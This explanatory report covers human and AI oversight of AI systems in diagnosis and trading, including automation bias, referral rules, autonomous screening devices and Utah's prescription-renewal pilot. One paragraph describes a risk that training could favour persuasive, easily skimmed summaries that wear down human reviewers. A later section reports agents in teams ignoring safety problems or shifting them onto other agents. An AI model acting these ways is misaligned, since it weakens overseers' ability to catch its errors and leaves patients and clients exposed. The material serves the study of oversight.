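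Errors are rarely equally harmful, so counting them isn't enough to judge a reviewer. The reviewer adds four errors for each one caught, but review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision. In eye screening, overturning a correct all-clear sends the patient to a specialist unnecessarily, while a missed disease can blind them. Overturning a correct warning can cause such a miss, so a clinic could let reviewers add referrals but not cancel them. On a trading desk, blocking a sound order usually forgoes a small profit, while an order like Citigroup's mistaken basket can cost millions. A reviewer who often blocks good trades could therefore still be useful for the largest orders.

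### Automation bias

The calculation treats c as fixed, but seeing the system's answer may make a reviewer catch fewer errors. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how far radiologists defer to AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) into standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggestion presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

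| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. At these rates, they would correct about five of the 12 wrong suggestions and wrongly change about five of the 28 right ones, so their review would barely reduce the number of errors. The least experienced would correct about two and wrongly change about six. The true harm would probably be smaller, because the categories are finely graded and some disagreements would not change a patient's care.

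Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

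Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A more accurate system therefore makes review harder, because the reviewer must raise fewer false alarms and will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

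### When people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when people had to choose between options, and did better when people had to create something, such as a text. Working together improved on both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

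Approving a trade or confirming a diagnosis means choosing between options, so these averages are discouraging for human review. But they cover many ways of dividing the work between people and AI, and some are much better than others.

AI seems to have helped radiologists find more cancers in German breast cancer screening. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.7 without it, and those using AI called back slightly fewer women for further tests. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. This alert appeared in about 1.5% of the examinations with AI and led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

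Radiologists chose when to use the system, so this was not a randomised trial, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The software also labelled clearly normal images in advance, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the alerts. Still, the contrast with Dratsch's experiment is informative because the German radiologists had already made their own judgement when an alert appeared, while Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion before making one.

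People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

### Diagnostic agents compared with physicians

If people add most when they are the stronger partner, how much they can add depends on how good the newest diagnostic agents are. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called MIRA on the records of 574 emergency patients in Boston, each with one of eight diseases. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, a second language model that answered from the real patient's documented history. It then ordered examinations, blood tests and scans, and received the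 results from the record before choosing a diagnosis and a treatment.

MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases. It did best on appendicitis, at 98.6%, and worst on pneumonia, at 72.4%. On 311 cases that physicians also worked through under the same conditions, MIRA scored 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of mostly junior doctors.

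MIRA also ordered 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had done, while the board-certified physicians ordered 28%, so part of its advantage may have come from asking for more information. In a separate test of 80 cases, it admitted every patient who needed to stay in hospital, but it also admitted 30% of the patients with a blood clot in the lung who could have gone home.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a larger lead on harder cases. It uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors, who decide together which question to ask or test to order next, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

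| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex published cases | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with textbooks and online references |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians' scores depend heavily on the conditions. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), they scored 20%. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those doctors were all generalists who could not consult a textbook, search engine or colleague. Allowing references in the new study raised the score by 14 percentage points. A hospital would normally pass such cases to specialists, and Microsoft has not compared its system with a specialist team.

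Both agents worked in simulations, where no patient's health depended on the outcome. MIRA's simulated patients gave clearer answers than frightened or confused people do, and the researchers left out cases whose records lacked essential information. All of MIRA's patients had one of eight known diseases, whereas people with several illnesses or none also come to a real emergency department. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose records MIRA used.

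Even so, the results agree with other evidence. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given real emergency patients' records made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. It is now reasonable to expect the best agents to be more accurate than most of the doctors who would review them when the diagnostic problem is defined and the information is already in the record.

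### What a less accurate reviewer can add

None of these comparisons had a physician review the agent's work, so they do not show how many of its errors a physician would catch. A simple calculation shows what is possible. Suppose an agent and a doctor each diagnose 1,000 patients independently. The agent is right 88% of the time and the doctor 78%, close to the figures for MIRA and the board-certified physicians. If their errors are unrelated, the results are:

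| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 686 |
| Only the agent is right | 194 |
| Only the doctor is right | 94 |
| Both are wrong | 26 |

The hospital misdiagnoses 120 patients if it always accepts the agent's answer and 220 if it always accepts the doctor's. If it instead orders another test or asks a specialist whenever the two disagree, and this always leads to the correct diagnosis, it misdiagnoses at most 26. The doctor's review can therefore help catch the agent's errors even though the doctor is less accurate.

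The real gain would be smaller, because MIRA and the physicians both did worse on pneumonia and urinary infections, which suggests they tend to fail on the same patients. The hospital would also have to settle almost 300 disagreements. And the doctor has to reach a diagnosis independently, because a doctor who has already seen the agent's answer will disagree with it less often, even when it is wrong.

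A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. A nurse can see that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest, or notice that the scan belongs to someone else. A trader may know that a client has just phoned to cancel an instruction, or that the person giving instructions is probably an impostor. Accuracy scores leave out most of this, because the records used to calculate them are all genuine and contain the information needed for the answer.

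To catch a system's mistakes, a reviewer needs a separate source of information. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced each of the four mistakes that their diagnostic agent made with high confidence to a single imaging report. A doctor who read only the same report could easily have made the same mistake, while one who looked at the scan or examined the patient might not have. At Citigroup, the trader checked the order against a total that the software had calculated from a faulty price, so the mistaken order appeared correct.

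### How automation wears down its supervisors

Reviewers gain their skill by doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes this practice while leaving people with the hardest part of the job. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated the routine work and left operators to monitor it and take over when something went wrong.

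Operators who seldom control a process by hand become slower and clumsier at it and have less feel for its current state. They also struggle to keep watching when almost nothing happens. Yet they have to take over when the process is behaving unusually, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge warned that this problem is hidden in the first generation of supervisors, because they learned their skills before automation and the next generation will not. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

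*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) suggests that using AI can quickly affect how well doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

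The doctors were experienced, so a lack of basic training does not explain the fall. But the researchers compared two periods after the fact, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between them. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to flag something, which would be easier to reverse.

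*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents. An agent can take steps faster than its user can read them, and it repeatedly stops to ask for permission. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept, which would weaken the next round of review.

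This loop resembles the unwanted strategies that trading systems learn from a badly chosen reward, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not something they have observed. Some of their evidence that attention declines comes from software developers' own accounts. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions. That difference is real, but a customer who approves one share purchase a day has a far easier task than a developer who approves hundreds of commands.

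Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. The policies may make matters worse, because a nominal reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and takes the blame when it fails. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using the algorithm. Green wrote about governments, but a hospital or trading firm could apply the same test by measuring c and f for its own reviewers.

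### What firms told the Bank of England

At three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). They also said that firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs, as such systems spread. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

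The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view among experts from finance, technology and universities who met that month. Members expected that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms moved agents from the back office into markets. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor individual components in real time, as well as the outputs. At the June meeting, according to its minutes, members noted that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although it "may not be practical in all contexts", and suggested simulated crises as an alternative.

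These are opinions, and none of the published summaries gives figures for how many bad decisions human approvers catch. Firms also save money if supervisors accept monitoring instead of approval. But the opinions fit the experimental evidence, and they came several months before Sarah Breeden called safeguards such as human approval unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. Automatic limits can replace approval for many trades, but diagnosis has no close equivalent.

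### Making review work better

Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the AI's, which may help if seeing the AI's answer causes the bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar methods in a study of 199 people. People using these methods accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they liked the methods less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

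So judging first may raise both c and f. It suits cases where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, or where the hospital can settle disagreements with another test. It also takes as long as doing the work without AI, which is more than 14 seconds.

**Planted test cases.** A firm can measure c, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by mixing known errors into the stream of decisions and counting how many they find. Airport security uses a similar method, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should help reviewers notice them. Wolfe and colleagues found in later experiments that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, partly restored people's ability to find rare ones.

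Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 200 planted errors, the margin is about seven percentage points either way. The firm must also plant decisions it knows are correct, since otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything, and it must remove every planted case before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is also surveillance of employees, and that people may start working to improve the scores instead of the reviews.

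Human reviewers could check fewer cases if they chose them well, and Bao and colleagues' results show how much the choice can matter. Their agent, Decision2Care, gives a probability for each option at every step instead of writing out its reasoning. It correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions, compared with 86.1 to 91.7% for versions of MIRA that ran on newer language models. In the 49.3% of cases where Decision2Care was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time, which means it was right only about 75% of the time in the rest.

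Suppose the reviewer from the first example, who catches half of all errors and overturns 2% of correct decisions, checks 1,000 of these diagnoses. The reviewer would correct about four errors and add about ten among the confident half, and correct about 64 and add about eight among the rest. Checking all 1,000 would leave about 85 errors, while checking only the less confident half would leave about 79 with half the work. The advantage might be smaller in practice, because patients who are difficult for the agent to diagnose are often difficult for doctors too. A hospital would also need to know that the agent's confidence stays reliable with its own patients, and to check a few of the confident cases, where errors would otherwise go unseen.

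**Regular practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested that operators should regularly control the process by hand or practise in a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who supervise agents. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a proposal from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, lists maintaining supervisors' skills among six controls that a financial firm should have. Neither this proposal nor Mitchell and colleagues' paper tests whether practice works.

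Aviation offers some evidence on what human reviewers should practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft were mostly intact, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying manually, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that doctors and traders should practise working out what is wrong, not only carrying out familiar procedures.

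Doctors can get this practice by reading old scans whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed, so a clinic doesn't have to withhold useful software from patients. The results also show whether the doctors' accuracy is falling. A trading desk can replay a turbulent day in a simulator with the agent switched off. New staff who have only worked with the agent will need more than refresher sessions, because they haven't learned the skills their older colleagues are trying to keep.

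## Deciding which cases the system may handle alone

When people cannot check every decision, they can use a referral arrangement, in which the system passes the cases that most need checking to a person and handles the rest alone. The difficulty is deciding which cases to refer.

### The referral rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A system should act alone only if

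chance of error × cost of an error < cost of referral

If an error is 100 times as bad as a referral, the system may act alone only when its chance of error is under 1%. It would handle a case with a 0.4% chance of error but refer one with a 3% chance, because handling cases like the second alone would be, on average, three times as bad as referring them. The comparison includes harm to health and lost time as well as money, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary specialist visits are acceptable to prevent one missed disease. In screening, the rule mainly affects patients the software would clear, since those it flags see a specialist anyway.

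The rule applies to each case, not to the average. A system might have a 0.1% chance of error in each of 900 cases and a 4.1% chance in each of another 100. It should refer those 100 to a person, even though its average of 0.5% looks safe.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true chance of error, but the system can only estimate it. Suppose the system estimates a 0.5% chance of error in each of 1,000 cases and handles them all. If the estimate is right, it makes about five errors, which are as bad as 500 referrals, or half as bad as referring every case. If the true chance is 3%, it makes about 30 errors, which are three times as bad as referring every case.

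Neural networks are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that one image-recognition network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on separate test data, cut the gap to about one point. This correction takes little computation, but confirming that it works for the most confident cases takes a lot of data. If a system makes no errors in n cases, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so even 300 cases without an error only put the limit at about 1%.

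The correction also depends on new cases resembling the test data. A model with two possible answers, "disease" and "no disease", must divide 100% between them even if the picture shows a disease that was absent from its training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested models on increasingly distorted images. As the distortion increased, the models' accuracy fell and their confidence became less reliable, even when that confidence had been corrected on undistorted images. A system's estimate of its chance of error can therefore be least reliable in the cases it should refer to a person.

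Designers can add fixed rules that the model cannot override, however high its confidence. For example, an eye-screening device can reject blurred pictures, pictures from unsupported cameras, and patients outside the age range in its trial. Such rules catch only the kinds of cases that someone thought to list.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule also treats the person as if they never made mistakes. If the person might be wrong too, referral makes sense only when

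system's chance of error − person's chance of error > cost of referral / cost of an error

Learning to defer is a way of training a system to make this comparison. Developers need past cases that include both the right answer and a human expert's decision. They give the model an extra option, "defer", besides its possible diagnoses. During training, the model receives a penalty for each wrong answer. If it defers, it receives a penalty for the referral, plus another if the expert was wrong. Training reduces the total penalty, so the model learns to defer where the expert tends to do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) presented an early version, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the method a firmer mathematical basis.

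The table shows how the results differ from Chow's rule if an error again costs 100 referrals.

| Case | System's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, common findings | 0.5% | 2% | Act alone | Act alone |
| Unusual disease | 8% | 2% | Refer | Refer |
| Picture too dark for anyone to read well | 20% | 20% | Refer | Do not refer |

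In the last row, involving the doctor adds cost without reducing the errors. The clinic should take another picture rather than let the system guess.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested CoDoC, a tool that learns which ranges of a diagnostic model's confidence score call for a clinician. It leaves the model itself unchanged. On past breast screening data from the UK, where two people normally read each mammogram, CoDoC would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

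Those results come from records in which clinicians had read every image. If clinicians read only the difficult ones, their accuracy may change, which would make the comparison the system learned out of date. Hiring new staff can have the same effect. Learning to defer therefore requires someone to keep measuring the accuracy of both the doctors and the software.

### A narrow question, answered alone

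The eye-screening device LumineticsCore avoids much of this difficulty by answering only whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of the device at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures, and a specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images.

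Of 852 people who completed the examinations, 33 (4%) had pictures the device could not grade. Among the other 819, it flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. A clinic has to retake an ungradable picture or refer the patient, rather than count the patient as cleared when nobody has checked them.

The device cleared 581 people, and 25 of them (4.3%) had the disease, which fails the 1% test. By Chow's rule, clearing them was worthwhile only if a miss was less than about 23 times as bad as a referral. But the trial deliberately recruited people at higher risk. At the same accuracy in a group where 10% have the disease, about 1.6% of cleared patients would have it, and the break-even point would rise to about 63 times. Retinopathy usually develops slowly and the patient should return in a year, so it is defensible to treat a miss as less than 63 times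 as bad as a referral, though it would not be for a suspected stroke.

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the device's performance and carries malpractice insurance, which gives it a financial reason not to clear doubtful cases. A company that earned money from each completed screening but paid nothing for a missed diagnosis would have a reason to refer too few patients.

### Clearing only normal X-rays

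ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a broader task but handles a smaller share of cases alone. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only when it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. It received European certification for this in 2022. Oxipit first runs the software on a hospital's past images, then has people check its reports, and only then lets it report alone.

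Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on the chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals for *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. Specialists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal. ChestLink would have cleared 130 images without a radiologist, of which 120 were normal, nine had less serious abnormalities and one had a critical abnormality. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal images as needing a radiologist, whereas the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3% as abnormal.

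The benefit was small, because the software would have removed less than a tenth of the workload. If the critical miss counted as much as 100 referrals, the 130 referrals saved would leave 30 to offset the other nine misses, or about three each. A hospital with a higher share of healthy patients should do better, since the software could clear more images and a smaller share of those would be abnormal. But the true rate of critical misses could plausibly be as high as 4%, because the estimate rests on a single critical miss in 130.

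### Whether software should read scans alone

In a 2020 letter, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America opposed autonomous reading and asked the FDA to wait until existing tools had built up a record under supervision. They argued that autonomous software often performs poorly on varied groups of patients, that hospitals use different equipment, and that nobody had defined a way to ensure that an algorithm stayed accurate, according to Ridley in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They also wanted software to use the context of a case and notice secondary findings, as a radiologist does.

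The societies represent people whose work this software would replace, and their letter is six years old. But the evidence on shortcuts and drift supports their points about equipment and monitoring. The loss of secondary findings also matters, because a patient whom LumineticsCore clears may still have glaucoma that a specialist might have noticed. Even so, the Danish results weaken the assumption that a human report is the safe alternative.

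The case for autonomous reading is strongest where there are few specialists, because referral may mean a wait of months or no reading at all. If referral does ten times as much harm while the harm from an error stays the same, the acceptable chance of error rises from 1% to 10%. The World Health Organization accepted a version of this argument in 2021, when it said that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis.

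Referral can fail in rich countries too. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an autonomous eye check at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye check, compared with only 22% of the second group. Of those the software flagged, 64% went on to see a specialist.

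At these rates, the usual referral would find the disease in at most 22 of every 100 young people who had it. If the software were as accurate as it is in adults, it would flag 87, and about 56 of those would reach a specialist. A less accurate examination can therefore be better than a more accurate one if many more patients get it.

### Preparing the decision for a clinician

Some diagnostic systems question the patient and draft a plan but leave the decision to a clinician. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a guardrailed version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations by text. AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history, while a separate component checks each message and removes individual medical advice. The system then drafts a summary, possible diagnoses, a plan and a message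 to the patient. A physician later edits or approves the draft, and the patient gets no advice until then.

The researchers compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restriction, using 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Evaluators rated AMIE's interviews and drafts more highly, and the decisions were better after a physician reviewed them. The human groups had little practice at withholding advice, which may have lowered their scores. Actors with scripted illnesses are also easier to interview than many real patients.

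Under this arrangement every case goes to a physician, but each referral takes less of the physician's time. However, the physician sees a fluent draft before forming an opinion, which makes automation bias more likely. The physician also depends on AMIE's questions, so a symptom it never asked about will not appear in the summary.

UpDoc's software manages medication for type 2 diabetes, and a clinician makes the main decision beforehand by specifying the treatment plan. The patient then reports data by voice or chat, and the software returns new instructions under that plan. UpDoc describes the software as the first FDA-cleared device in which patients talk to a large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*.

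Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier voice assistant of this kind in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*. After eight weeks, 13 of 16 patients who used it had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of 16 in ordinary care. The trial was tiny, and the assistant did not run on a modern language model. But insulin dosing suits this design because clinicians already adjust doses by simple rules, and a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the new dose works.

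### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether software can be given autonomy in stages as it proves reliable. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

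The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the rules. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks the photo against a national prescription network and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient whether the medicine works, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.

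If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it refers the case. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The software may renew only 192 listed medicines, none of them controlled substances, and it may not start or change a treatment.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
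| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Sources describe the phases differently. Nonalgorithmic says the figures of 250 and 1,000 apply to each group of medicines. If those groups are the nine classes in the agreement's list, physicians would have to approve 2,250 requests in advance instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians will sample only 10% of cases in phase two. These differences affect how much evidence the state will have before most renewals go unchecked.

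#### Results

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first physician hesitated, so their review could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

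Reviewers thought 31% of the cases the software declined to renew, or about 87 in every 1,000 requests, were overly cautious referrals. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If a wrong renewal is 100 times as bad as a referral, approving more is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 100 of the newly approved renewals is wrong, and 87 cases are too few to show that the error rate is that low.

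Later figures are less impressive. Nonalgorithmic cites company data, obtained by local journalists, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Many requests may have stopped before any recommendation, for example at the identity check. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of them.

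Nobody has reported serious harm so far. About three months into the pilot, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said the known disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also said that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

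#### The critics

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started and in April called for its immediate suspension. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the medicine still works. Patients who miss these checks may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a fair answer for phase one, but the board's objection mainly concerns later phases.

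Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions should be compared with ordinary renewals rather than careful ones, and it might do better. The published agreement rates don't show whether it does, because they don't measure how often ordinary renewals are wrong.

Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes. The software has patients answer questions about their tests, but a patient who doesn't know that a result was abnormal can't report it. In a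 May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to patients' records. Such a requirement seems necessary for medicines that depend on a recent test, and under a simple rule the system could refer anyone whose result is missing.

### The trading counterpart

A trading firm can use the same rule with an advantage that doctors lack, because it knows the size of each order in advance. Take an agent that makes a mistake in one order in 1,000 and loses 10% of the order's value when it does. If a person's approval costs $2 in time, the agent should act alone on orders below

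$2 / (0.001 × 0.10) = $20,000

and ask for approval above that. If a mistake can lose the whole amount, as when Lobstar Wilde gave away its holdings, the threshold falls to $2,000.

The owner also needs a cap on total spending, because an agent that splits a $100,000 purchase into 20 orders of $5,000 never reaches the threshold for a single order. A list of permitted instruments limits the size of losses, for example by ruling out the sale of shares the agent does not own. Doctronic's list of medicines similarly excludes those whose misuse would do the most harm.

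These limits don't depend on the agent's confidence, so they work even if its estimates are badly wrong. A safe fallback is also easier to find in trading than in medicine. When no one has time to approve a fast trade, the software can reject it and the firm usually misses only a small profit, whereas a clinic that turns away a doubtful case leaves the patient without an answer.

### Software as the supervisor

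Some developers want a second AI system to decide when a person should step in. The US government health research agency ARPA-H plans this in ADVOCATE, a programme to build an AI agent for people with heart disease. The agent would use health records and wearable-device data to book appointments, adjust medication and support diet and exercise, according to Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026). The agency hopes to get FDA authorisation in about three years. A separate supervisory agent would monitor the safety and effectiveness of clinical agents in use. Doctronic's proposal already includes a language model that reviews every patient interaction.

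Software supervisors are attractive because they can check every action. If a clinical agent takes 10,000 actions and 100 are wrong, a supervisor that catches 60% of the errors and questions 2% of the correct actions would send 258 cases to people. Reviewers could manage that number, and nearly a quarter of the cases would be real errors, compared with 1% of all actions. The supervisor would still miss 40 of the 100 errors.

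This works best if the supervisor can stop an action or refer it but cannot approve one that the ordinary rules would refer. Its false alarms then lead only to unnecessary referrals. The 60% is also optimistic if both agents run on the same language model or see the same incomplete record, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Adding agents can make a system less safe, because language-model agents that behave safely alone may behave less safely in teams. Srinivasan and Matthews (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that much of this difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety problems that affected the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems, explain them away or treat them as another agent's job. The gap between behavior alone and in teams was not consistently smaller for more capable models. Anthropic's Mythos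 Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

Srinivasan and Matthews found that it helped to make a single agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, or to have a coordinating agent publish a document with the safety requirements. Having the agents criticise one another's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help. A hospital should therefore test mutual review among agents before counting it as a safeguard. ADVOCATE's separate supervisor looks closer to what worked, although Srinivasan and Matthews did not test heart care.

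Someone must still check the AI supervisor. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn, in an international report on research priorities for AI safety, that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight that AI carries out. A hospital can at least plant known errors among the agent's actions and count how many the supervisor catches, as it would for a human reviewer. The hospital should also have people examine some of the actions the supervisor let through.

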